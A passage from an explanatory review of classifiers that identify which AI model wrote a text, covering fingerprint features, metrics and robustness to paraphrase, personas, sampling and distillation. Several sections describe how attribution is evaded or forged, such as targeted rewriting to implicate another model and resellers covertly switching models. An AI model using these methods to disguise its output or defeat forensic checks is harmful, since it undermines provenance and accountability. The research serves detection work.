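# How well classifiers that identify which AI model wrote a text or program withstand paraphrasing and disguise

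## What a model-attribution classifier does and how it can be misled

A model-attribution classifier is a program that names the AI model that produced a text or piece of code. It chooses from a list of candidates, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using only the text, without server logs, account records or a signature. This is possible because each model has statistical habits that its makers did not intend, such as favourite words, stock openings and a way of laying out lists. Together, these habits are called the model's fingerprint. A customer paying for an expensive model might use a classifier to check that the service isn't secretly running a cheaper one, and an investigator might use it to find out which model wrote a fraudulent letter.

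Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, built their classifier in the usual way. They sent the same prompts to five chat models, collected 11,000 responses from each and labelled every response with the model that wrote it. They used 10,000 responses per model for training and kept 1,000 for testing. The classifier began as a neural network that could already turn a text into a string of numbers. The researchers added one output for each of the five models and adjusted the network until the correct output was usually the highest. For a new text, the classifier computes a score for each model and reports the one with the highest score. It identified the correct model for 97.1% of the test responses.

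Simpler methods also work. One classifier that Armstrong (2026) tested on financial-risk texts in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* just counts words and word pairs, gives less weight to those that appear in most of the texts, and learns how strongly each weighted count favours each candidate model. The shared prompts matter for any method, because if one model had answered cookery questions and another legal ones, a classifier could score well by distinguishing recipes from contracts.

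Attribution identifies which model wrote a text, whereas AI-or-human detection only determines whether a model wrote it. When Armstrong had a model restyle the texts, attribution accuracy fell from 98.7% to 29.0%, but detection stayed close to perfect against human-written company filings. Attribution also differs from reading a watermark, which is a pattern that a provider deliberately inserts during generation and that someone with the right key can read back. Attribution doesn't need the provider's cooperation, but it relies on a fingerprint that nobody designed to survive editing.

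### Where the task came from

Model attribution grew out of stylometry, the study of who wrote a text by measuring its style. The classic case is the Federalist Papers, 85 essays published anonymously in the late eighteenth century to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Scholars disputed who wrote twelve of them, and most studies of their vocabulary and sentence structure point to James Madison. Such studies assumed that the writer had not tried to disguise their style. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) asked 45 people to write one passage that hid their own style and another that imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy, then tested classifiers trained only on ordinary prose. Hiding reduced the classifiers' accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, and imitation succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the classifier. In July 2020, Tay, Bahri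 and colleagues extended attribution to machine-written text in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, showing that one could infer from text alone which variant of a single model had written it. The same year, Uchendu, Le and colleagues tested attribution across different generators in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*. They gave news headlines to eight text generators, added the human-written articles, and trained classifiers to identify which of the nine authors wrote each text. Their best classifier averaged 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the F1 score, explained below). One based on subject matter reached only 0.38, so differences in subject matter could not fully explain the best classifier's score.

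### Reading a score

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the classifier names the right model. It means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two equally common candidates and 20% with five. Sun and colleagues reached 59.8% with a classifier that told four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports the same accuracy for a classifier that used words and short character strings to tell Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B. That score is more than double the chance level for four candidates but not much better than chance for two.

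Accuracy can also flatter a classifier when some candidates are commoner than others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a classifier sorts 1,000 texts by four models, and that model A wrote most of them:

| True source | Answer "A" | Answer "B" | Answer "C" | Answer "D" | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 680 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 700 |
| Model B | 10 | 85 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Model C | 10 | 5 | 85 | 0 | 100 |
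| Model D | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

A table like this is a confusion matrix. Each row holds the texts that one model wrote, each column holds the texts the classifier attributed to one model, and the correct answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy here is (680 + 85 + 85 + 40) / 1,000, or 89%, but a program that always answered "A" would get 70%. The classifier does poorly on model D, attributing 60 of that model's 100 texts to A.

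Macro-F1 exposes the weakness. For each candidate one first computes

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (texts the candidate wrote + texts the classifier gave it),

which falls both when the classifier misses a candidate's texts and when it pins other models' texts on that candidate. Model A gets 2 × 680 / (700 + 760), or 0.93. B and C get 0.85 each, and D gets 0.57. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the four, 0.80, so that rare candidates count as much as common ones. The program that always answers "A" would score 0.21. When the candidates are equally common the two measures usually sit close together. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, who gave every candidate the same number of texts, report both, and on familiar kinds of text their classifier scored 99.72% on each.

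Neither number shows which models the classifier confuses with each other, but the confusion matrix does. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, trained a classifier on C programs by five models and got 95.4% of the answers right. The classifier correctly identified only 723 of the 800 DeepSeek-V3 programs (90.4%), and it attributed most of the rest to other companies' models (Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4.1).

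The drop in accuracy caused by disguise should be measured against undisguised texts written under the same conditions. Brennan and colleagues compared their disguised passages with the writers' existing work, which also differed in subject and occasion. When Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated the study with new writers, they added a control group that disguised nothing. With ten candidate authors (a chance level of 10%), the classifier identified 37% of the control group, 22% of the imitators and 14% of those hiding their style. Disguise still lowered accuracy, but even the undisguised essays were hard to attribute, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the original study probably overstated the effect. Any test on AI models can overstate it in the same way if the altered texts also differ from the training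 texts in some other respect.

### Closed and open sets

All the scores so far come from closed-set tests, in which the true source is always among the candidates. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024) gives the usual definition of attribution, a function that takes a text and returns one of *k* labels, one for each known generator. There is no label for "none of these". In an open set, the text may come from a model that is not among the candidates, and a plain closed-set classifier will still attribute it to one of them.

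Sun and colleagues showed what this looks like. They took six models, trained a classifier on five of them and gave it the output of the sixth. When Grok was the one left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its responses to ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was left out, 55.9% of its responses went to Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft. Nobody had altered a word of these texts. (The experiment was meant to measure which models resemble each other, and it does that well. As attribution, every one of those answers is wrong.)

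One remedy is to let the classifier flag a text as unfamiliar. Armstrong left out each of seven models in turn and measured how well a classifier could separate the missing model's texts from those of the six it was trained on. Scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 depending on the missing model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, found a larger problem with book-length texts, where the performance of existing methods fell by as much as 70% on author models absent from training. When the candidates are model families, as in Ko and colleagues' work, GPT-3 and GPT-6 both count as "GPT", so a new release from a listed family has a correct label even though the classifier was trained on none of its texts.

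### What a robustness test takes for granted

A robustness test runs the classifier again on altered versions of the texts. Interpreting the result requires knowing what the person altering the texts wants to achieve, what that person knows about the classifier, and which texts the classifier was trained on. Every test involves choices about all three, though they aren't always stated.

Start with the aim. Somebody may want only to hide the source, and then any wrong answer will do. Or they may want to implicate a particular other model, as Brennan's volunteers tried to pass for McCarthy. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, put the difference into two formulas. Let *S* be the source model, *T* the model to be implicated, and *e(x)* the name the classifier gives to the rewritten text *x*. Then

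source-evasion rate = Pr[*e(x)* ≠ *S*], and target success rate = Pr[*e(x)* = *T*].

If someone rewrites a GPT summary to look like Gemini's and the classifier assigns it to Grok, the rewrite counts as source evasion but not as target success. Since *T* is never *S*, the target success rate cannot exceed the source-evasion rate, and the gap between them can be wide. With four candidates, random guessing yields 75% source evasion but only 25% target success. The classifiers in this study were right about 85.9% of unmodified summaries on average, so about 14% of the texts counted as evasions before any rewriting. The best attack that Yuan and colleagues tried far exceeded these baselines on both measures, with a target success rate of 60.8%. In a closed set, even evasion without a target does some harm to third parties, because the classifier has to name a model that didn't write the text,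 although the person evading doesn't choose which one.

A rewriter is any model or program that changes a text while trying to keep its meaning, and the kind used depends on the aim. Generic rewriting, such as paraphrasing, translating or summarizing, doesn't imitate a particular model. It may not be meant to deceive anyone, as when a student has a chatbot smooth out a paragraph. Targeted rewriting is meant to make the classifier attribute the text to one chosen model.

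Attackers may know anything from nothing to everything about the classifier. Someone who has a copy of it, or can query it freely, could keep rewriting a text until the classifier gave the desired answer. Most tests give attackers much less access. Armstrong, and Yuan and colleagues, both describe their attackers as "grey-box", meaning partly informed, but the two sets of attackers knew different amounts. Armstrong's rewriting model was told only that somebody would be analysing style, and it got one attempt per text. Yuan's attackers had no access to the target classifiers either, but they had collected their own labelled texts from the same models and trained a stand-in classifier to practise on. This is a realistic advantage, since anyone can buy output from a commercial model. Accuracy measured against an uninformed rewriter is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of accuracy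 against an informed one.

The classifier's training data is the easiest of these assumptions to overlook, and it can reverse a result. A clean-trained classifier is trained only on unmodified output, while a rewrite-trained classifier is trained on texts altered in the same way as those in the test. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the responses of their five chat models and still got 91.4% accuracy. They had trained that classifier on paraphrases, however, so the result doesn't show that paraphrasing hardly matters. Armstrong tested both kinds of training with the same type of classifier (based on short character strings) and the same seven candidates. The classifier named the right source for 51.0% of the paraphrased passages when trained on originals alone, and for 99.8% when its training set included rewritten examples.

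The 99.8% means that paraphrasing left enough of a trace to tell the seven models apart. The 51.0% comes from a classifier that had not been trained on paraphrased text. The gap probably arises because a classifier trained only on clean text relies on whatever separates the models most easily there, and much of that is wording, which a paraphraser replaces. Training on paraphrased text lets the classifier rely more on whatever differences remain, including any regularities in how that paraphraser rewrites each model's prose.

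An investigator with a suspicious text usually has to rely on a classifier trained only on unaltered text. They may not know that anyone rewrote the text, or with what tool, so they have no matching examples to train on. Training on other kinds of rewriting might help. Armstrong used four kinds (paraphrase, translation into another language and back, restyling to match company filings written by humans, and rewriting on request to defeat stylistic analysis), training on three at a time and testing on the fourth. Accuracy averaged 95.7%, with a low of 83.4% on the restyled texts. That is much better than without any training on rewritten text, but all four kinds came from the same experimental set-up, and Armstrong warns against expecting the same accuracy on a truly new kind of rewriting.

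## The traits that identify a model's prose, and how far instructions hide them

Sun and colleagues could name the source of 97.1% of replies from five chat models, but that score doesn't show how easily someone could hide the source, which depends on the traits that identify the model. Pasting a reply into a plain-text email, for example, removes bold headings but leaves the word choice intact. To find out which traits mattered, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on what was left. The new scores therefore show how much identifying information the altered text still contains. A classifier trained on unaltered replies would probably do worse on the altered text.

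The five chat models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers ran the same tests on four small open models from different companies, each in a "base" version, trained only to continue text, and an "instruct" version, trained further to answer requests.

| Text given to the classifier | Chat models (chance 20%) | Instruct models (chance 25%) | Base models (chance 25%) |
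|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Special characters removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Remaining words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Markdown only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |

### Words carry most of the signal

Special characters here are punctuation, extra spaces and the markdown symbols that chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. Removing them lowered the chat-model classifier's accuracy by two points, and shuffling the remaining words lowered it by another six. Shuffling preserves only which words a reply contains and how often each occurs, but the classifier still attributed almost nine in ten replies correctly.

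Shuffling the letters destroys the words too, and accuracy falls to 39.1%. The five models' letter frequencies are nearly identical, so it is unclear why accuracy stays above the 20% expected by chance. Text length is one possible reason, since shuffling doesn't change it.

In the markdown test, Sun and colleagues kept the bold and italic type, headings, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks, and replaced all other text with "xxx". The classifier still identified the right chat model 73.1% of the time. Claude wrote many replies without any bold type or headings, whereas GPT-4o tended to number its points and put the key phrase of each in bold. Yet removing all this formatting and the punctuation from the full replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two percentage points. Stripping the formatting does little to disguise a reply, because the words alone identify most of the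 replies that the layout would have identified.

Layout habits seem to come mostly from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The classifier was only 38.5% accurate when it used the base models' markdown, probably because these models mostly write plain text. The training changes a model's output so much that a classifier could tell the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B apart 96.8% of the time.

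A simpler classifier, based on counts of words and word pairs, correctly identified the source of 85.5% of the chat models' replies and shows which words matter. The words and phrases that marked GPT-4o's replies included "such as", "certainly" and "overall". Claude's included "here", "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. These words are all common, so a single use is weak evidence, but a reply of a few hundred words contains many such clues, which the classifier combines.

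The opening of a reply is especially informative. Given only the first token (a word or a piece of one), the classifier was right about half the time for both the chat and the instruct models. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", while Claude usually referred back to the prompt. Accuracy rose when the classifier was given more of the reply, levelling off at about 256 tokens.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) explains why a single token can reveal so much about which model produced it. When a user asks a model to name a random colour, the probability of each answer depends on how the model divides words into tokens, how often each word occurred in its training data, how later training shifted its preferences and how the software picks the final answer. Two models rarely match on all four. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 similar requests, such as "Name a sound", to 94 models and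 recorded how often each model gave each answer. Forty new one-word answers then identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance. The method requires questioning the model, so it can't identify the source of an existing text. But it shows that a model can have a fingerprint that doesn't depend on layout, sentence structure or stock transitions.

An opening is also easy to delete. Modarres and colleagues tested this on eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They cut 15 words from each end of every reply longer than 50 words, then removed the formatting, then the punctuation, capitals and emojis. With all their measurements combined, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.1%, 71.9% and finally 67.0%, where chance is 12.5%. With only length, layout, punctuation and repetition, it fell from 52.4% to 25.6%. With only counts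 of words and short character strings, it fell from 80.1% to 67.8%, so these counts alone worked about as well as the full set of measurements on the fully stripped text.

Word choice ranks first in both experiments, although the losses are larger in Modarres and colleagues' tests than in Sun and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Modarres and colleagues had about 640 replies per model to train on, compared with Sun and colleagues' 10,000. Modarres and colleagues also used a simpler classifier and more candidate models.

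### What a model mentions

Word counts reflect both how a model phrases a point and which points it makes. Image captions help to separate the two, because every model describes the same picture. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o caption 10,000 images and trained a classifier to name the captioner. It was right 99.7% of the time, and 99.4% of the time after the researchers shuffled the words. When they shuffled the letters, accuracy fell to 34.5%, about the same as guessing among three models, and the classifier assigned nearly every caption to Gemini.

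The researchers then reduced each caption to its keywords, which removes almost all phrasing, and accuracy was 92.9%. Claude's captions emphasized lighting, Gemini's emphasized camera angle and image quality, and GPT-4o's emphasized what the image "depicts" or "features". Much of the fingerprint therefore lay in which details the models described. Anyone who disguises a text by rewording it while keeping its meaning also keeps most of those details, which probably helps explain why Sun and colleagues' rewrite-trained classifier did so well on paraphrases.

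Models also differ in what they write about when nobody gives them a subject. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports 80.4% accuracy in identifying the model family from such output and 49.6% in identifying the individual model. The subjects also varied with the style of the prompt. Punctuation-only prompts tended to produce mathematics and programming, while expository prompts produced more medicine and biology. Choice of subject will therefore help a classifier only if the texts it examines came from prompts similar to those behind its training texts.

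### Instructions on length, format and task

The tests so far altered texts after a model had written them. A user can also instruct the model to write differently, which takes no extra tool. Sun and colleagues tried two such instructions on the four small instruct models. Asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking instead for plain text without bold type, lists or markdown lowered it to 91.4%. The models did follow the instructions, so the losses weren't small because the instructions had been ignored. The results are consistent with the removal tests, in which layout helped the classifier but wasn't essential.

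Ko and colleagues gave newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, stricter instructions, telling them in every prompt to write 90 to 220 words of continuous prose with no title, list, markdown, introduction or closing remark. Sun and colleagues' method, retrained on these texts, still identified the correct model family out of five 99.56% of the time. Length remained a small clue, as Mistral's texts averaged 162 words and Claude's 199. But in both experiments, the training and test texts came from prompts with the same instructions. Neither experiment tested a classifier trained on ordinary replies against plain, short ones, the situation an investigator is more likely to face.

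Instructions hide the source much better when they supply the words. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of mostly open-ended prompts and tested it on a fourth set with five kinds of task:

| Task | Accuracy (chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining four source notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a given passage | 35.9% |

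All five tasks came from a prompt set that the classifier wasn't trained on, so unfamiliar prompts alone can't account for the gap. A model that rewrites a passage takes its subject, its facts and much of its vocabulary from the passage, which leaves the model fewer of the choices that the classifier depends on. Each row covers only 40 prompts, but the difference between the top three rows and the bottom two is far too large to be noise. High scores from open-ended prompts are least likely to hold for summaries, edited drafts and reports compiled from notes, which are all common uses of chatbots.

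### Roles and personas

Some systems give several models the same narrow role, which might make them write more alike. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, studied a system in which models assess political statements. The system conceals which model wrote what because models sometimes treat each other's work too leniently. Dietrich tested whether the prose still identified the author.

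Dietrich trained T5, a small language model, to identify which model had written an analysis of a statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 statements five times under the same instructions. Output from a Qwen and a Llama model formed a fifth class, labelled "unknown". Dietrich trained the classifier on the analyses of 44 statements and tested it on those of the other 11, rotating until every statement had been used for testing. Its macro-F1 was 0.991. On 24 further statements it was 0.978, with Claude and Mistral the easiest to recognise (an F1 of 1.000 each) and Gemini the hardest (0.945). About 440 training texts were enough to reach 0.977.

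One obvious clue was that GPT-5.2 kept writing "not verifiable as stated". But the subject determined most of the words, and the classifier worked from the small part that remained. Dietrich compared the analyses with a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives distinctive words more weight. Two analyses of the same statement by the same model scored 0.589 on average. Analyses of different statements by the same model scored 0.104, hardly more than the 0.082 for analyses by different models.

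This is good evidence that a shared role doesn't make models indistinguishable. It is weaker evidence about disguise, because the role was the same in training and testing. (The "unknown" class was also less of a challenge than it sounds. The training set contained labelled output from the same Qwen and Llama models, which made them in effect a fifth candidate.)

Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on texts written under a neutral instruction, then tested them on texts the models wrote in the role of a patent specialist or a member of an online question-and-answer community. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.56% to 95.04%. The topics also changed between training and testing, so the persona probably accounts for only part of that small loss.

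Short answers are more vulnerable to instructions. When Parikh told 14 models "You are Ava, a friendly assistant.", identification from their one-word answers fell by 9 to 16 percentage points, depending on the number of questions. Even "You are a helpful assistant." lowered it by 6 to 9 points. Asking more questions made up for most of this. With 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy was 91% under the Ava persona, against 100% with no persona. Parikh also cites a test by Chen and colleagues in which one sentence about tone lowered a score for detecting copies of a model from 0.978 to 0.547. That test used short, structured outputs, where a small change in wording can affect a large share of the clues.

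### Asking a model to write like someone else

Giving a model a persona doesn't specify a writing style. The 2026 study that comes closest to asking a model to write unlike itself is *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, which tests imitation. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models samples by 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen for their consistent styles, and asked for new text in each reviewer's style. One version of the prompt contained little more than this request, while the other added detailed guidance on which features of style to copy.

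Gupta and Ishihara judged the results by using a neural network to represent each text's style as a list of numbers and measuring the distance between texts. Reviews by the same person were on average 0.197 apart, and reviews by different people 0.371. An imitation counted as successful if it was within 0.265 of the sample. Most models had difficulty meeting this threshold. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human reviewers repeat their own. Most models' imitations formed separate groups, far from the reviewers they were supposed to match. A source-attribution test on the human reviews and the six models' texts supported the explanation that each model had kept its own preferred words and phrases.

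*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports similar results from four collections of everyday writing. Showing the models examples of a person's prose helped, but they still struggled to reproduce the style, especially in informal writing. However, both studies mainly measure whether an imitation matches the target style. A text can fail to match it and still differ enough from the model's usual style to mislead a classifier.

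Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that when one model takes over a conversation from another, its replies drift towards the style of the earlier ones, even if nobody asks it to imitate them. Tian was studying resellers who might answer the first few turns with the expensive model a customer had paid for, then secretly switch to a cheaper one. The cheaper model receives the whole conversation so far, including the expensive model's replies.

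Tian trained classifiers on ordinary conversations, each with a single model, and set the threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of the expensive model's own replies (in practice 6% to 10%). When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered from the start, the classifier flagged 97% of its replies as not being Claude Sonnet 5.5's. When DeepSeek took over from Sonnet after four turns, it flagged 72%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. Across ten pairs of models, switching mid-conversation raised the log-odds that the classifier gave to the earlier model by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by almost 700. Those odds usually start out very small, so the classifier still caught many of the replies.

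Further experiments traced the effect to style. When Tian rewrote the earlier turns in a third model's style, the new replies became more like that model's instead. Copying explains little of the effect, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-term sequences appeared in the earlier turns. Formatting played a part, especially between models from the same company, where removing the markdown reduced the shift by 63%.

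The effect varied widely with the model being imitated. When DeepSeek took over a conversation from GPT-6.1 Sol, the classifier still flagged 92% of DeepSeek's replies, down from 98%. Retraining the classifier on conversations that switched models partway through helped with DeepSeek after Sonnet (from 72% to 83%), helped less with Haiku (from 54% to 62%), and did not help with MiniMax M3, which was absent from the training data and stayed at 55%.

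Models imitated each other by accident but failed to imitate reviewers on request, partly because the two tests set different standards. Tian's models only had to come close enough to Sonnet to avoid being flagged, whereas Gupta and Ishihara's had to pass for a particular person. Another chatbot's style is also probably closer to a model's own than a reviewer's is. A prompt containing several pages of another model's prose may therefore hide which model wrote a text better than an instruction to write differently.

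### Sampling settings

A user with access to a model's temperature setting can also change how it picks its words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature affects how the software chooses among them. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, so the same prompt produces more varied text.

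Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which sampling settings had produced a reply, using only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers told two sampling methods apart with at most 59.6% accuracy (chance was 50%) and identified which of five temperatures between 0 and 1 had been used with 37.9% accuracy (chance was 20%). The settings evidently leave only a faint trace in the text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found no systematic effect of temperature on style in either of the two languages it studied.

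Ko and colleagues found that classifiers identified models less accurately when the temperature was raised. They trained several classifiers on an existing collection of model-written texts and tested them on texts that the models had generated at a higher temperature. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method dropped from 89.9% to 70.2%, and that of Ko and colleagues' own classifier from 99.8% to 89.7%. This test deserves more weight than the other two studies because it measures attribution itself. A change too subtle to reveal the temperature may still make a model's favourite words less frequent, enough for a classifier to confuse it with a similar model. Temperatures above 1 may also reduce accuracy more than the range from 0 to 1 that the other two studies examined. Dietrich's near-perfect scores come from texts generated at 0.3, which favours a model's most habitual phrasing, and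 Dietrich expects that higher temperatures might weaken the fingerprint.

### Fingerprints learned from another model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples. Unlike prompts and sampling settings, it changes the model itself, including the traits that make up its fingerprint. Developers often fine-tune on text from another model because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. The model that supplies the text is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student.

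In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a model's fingerprint depended far more on the source of its fine-tuning text than on the underlying base model. When they fine-tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on replies from Llama's instruct version and the other on replies from Gemma's. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

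Fine-tuning a student model on a teacher model's replies trains the student to assign a higher probability to each next token in those replies. After thousands of replies, the student has picked up the teacher's openings, transitions and layout, and tends to include the same kinds of content in its answers. Attribution classifiers measure these traits, so they will often attribute the student's text to the teacher if the teacher is on the list of candidates and the student isn't.

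Ko and colleagues confirmed this with six students whose developers had disclosed the teacher. The classifier chose among the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, each of which had taught two of the students. It attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to the teacher's family. It identified both of GPT's students as GPT, although one was built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model. These labels correctly identified the source of the style but not the model that wrote the text, even though nobody had tried to disguise anything.

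Some widely used models show the same pattern, although their developers haven't disclosed a teacher. Ko and colleagues' classifier assigned 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's texts and 84.7% of GLM 5.2's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. They rightly don't infer that the developers trained on Claude's or GPT's output, since similar training data or the amount of chatbot text on the web could also make two models alike. Asking the model isn't a reliable test either, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash introduced itself as ChatGPT in 64% of Tian's fresh conversations.

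A student model keeps some traits of its own. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a teacher's replies from its student's, and their accuracy was 74.6% for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, with 50% as chance. An investigator can therefore reduce confusion between the two by adding the student to the list of candidates, but only after learning that the student exists and collecting enough of its output to train on.

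## What paraphrasing, translating and summarizing erase

When a second model paraphrases, translates or summarizes a text, it drops many of the words that point to the source model and adds words of its own. Most of a model's fingerprint lies in word choice, so such generic rewriting threatens attribution more than any change to the layout. But a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps much of what the source model chose to mention, so part of the fingerprint survives.

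### How rewriting weakens a clue

Suppose a phrase occurs in 30% of model A's replies and 3% of model B's, and each model wrote half the replies. A reply containing the phrase is then ten times as likely to come from A as from B. If three phrases each occur at these rates, independently of one another, a reply containing all three is 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times as likely to come from A.

Now a rewriter goes over the reply. If the phrase is there, it survives 20% of the time. In every other case, whether the rewriter removed the phrase or never found it, there is a 5% chance that the rewriter inserts it, because its own vocabulary includes the phrase too. The share of A's rewritten replies that contain the phrase is

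0.30 × 0.20 + (1 − 0.30 × 0.20) × 0.05 = 0.107,

or 10.7%. The same calculation for B gives 5.6%. Each phrase now favours A by only 1.92 to 1, and all three together by about 7 to 1.

If the rewriter only removed phrases, each would turn up less often, in 6% of A's rewritten replies and 0.6% of B's. It would still favour A ten to one. Inserting phrases makes them ambiguous, because a phrase in a rewritten reply may have come from the rewriter.

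A classifier trained only on unaltered text has learned the original rates of 30% and 3%, so it computes odds of 1,000 to 1 for a rewritten reply with all three phrases. Those odds imply about one error in 1,000 such replies, but the classifier is wrong about once in eight. Rewriting makes it overconfident as well as less accurate, and a user can't fix this by trusting only its most confident answers.

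Missing phrases also mislead the classifier. An unaltered reply with none of the three phrases is 2.7 times as likely to come from B as from A. Rewriting raises the share of A's replies with none of them from 34% to 71%, so the classifier attributes most of A's replies to B. Its overall accuracy falls from 78.5% to 56.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In this example, training the classifier on rewritten replies would correct its odds but wouldn't change any of its answers, because the best rule is still to name A whenever at least one phrase appears. But real clues fade at different rates, so such training can also improve the answers, as it did in Armstrong's test.

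### What no classifier can recover

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, rules out one hope: rewriting can't add information about the source. Let *S* be the source model, *X* the original text and *Y* the rewritten text. If the rewriter works from *X* alone, without knowing *S*, then

I(*S*; *Y*) ≤ I(*S*; *X*),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much seeing the text reduces one's uncertainty about the source. The reasoning is short. Anyone who has the original can run the rewriter on it and then apply whatever method works best on rewritten texts. The best possible method for originals therefore can't do worse than the best possible method for rewrites.

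The two sides are equal if no relevant information is lost, for example if the rewriter swaps each word for a fixed substitute. A classifier trained on the rewritten text could learn the substitutes and do as well as before, while one trained on the original text would fail.

The inequality limits only the best possible classifier, so a flawed one can still, by luck, do better on rewritten text than on the originals. It also requires that the rewriting use no information about the source beyond the text itself. If each model rewrites its own output, the choice of rewriter reveals the source, and the rewritten text may well carry more of the fingerprint than the original.

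The inequality does not determine how much accuracy is lost. Working that out requires a measure of how much two models' outputs overlap. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used the total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that model A's output falls in the set and the probability that model B's does. It is 0 if the two models produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text. If a text is equally likely to come from either model, no classifier can be right more often than (1 + TV)/2.

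Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem concerns a related score, the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random text from one source above a random text from the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It can't exceed

1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Sadasivan and colleagues applied their theorem to AI and human text, but it holds for any two sources, including two AI models. In the example above, rewriting lowers the TV between A's and B's use of the three phrases from 0.57 to 0.13, which lowers the highest possible AUROC from 0.91 to 0.62. Retraining a classifier on those three phrases cannot raise that limit.

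Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) for real models' prose, and it is very hard to estimate from samples, so the theorem doesn't predict how well a particular classifier will do. The theorem also covers only methods that judge a text by the text itself. Krishna, Song and colleagues make this point in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) and propose that a provider store everything its model writes and search the store for passages with the same meaning as a suspicious text. This search works however closely the model's style resembles someone else's. Several texts known to share a source also help, since weak clues add up across them. With a single text and no archive, the theorem's limits still apply, and only experiments can show how much overlap real rewriters create.

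### Why a faithful rewrite keeps part of the fingerprint

Suppose two models answer a question about headaches. One lists six causes and says when to see a doctor, while the other gives two causes and a home remedy. A paraphraser can reword every sentence in both answers, but if it drops the advice about seeing a doctor or adds a third cause to the shorter answer, it changes the meaning. A paraphraser that follows instructions to preserve the meaning therefore also preserves each model's choices about what to include.

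Sun and colleagues found signs that such choices differ between models. They compared pairs of replies to the same prompt with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning more than in exact wording. Pairs from different chat models scored 0.220 on average, and pairs from the same model scored 0.482. They also had a language model describe the differences between replies. According to its descriptions, ChatGPT gave more background and explanation, while Claude kept to the essential points.

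To test how much of the fingerprint survives rewriting, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase every reply, translate it into Chinese, or summarize it in one paragraph. They then trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text.

| Text given to the classifier | Chat models (chance 20%) | Instruct models (chance 25%) | Base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
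| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
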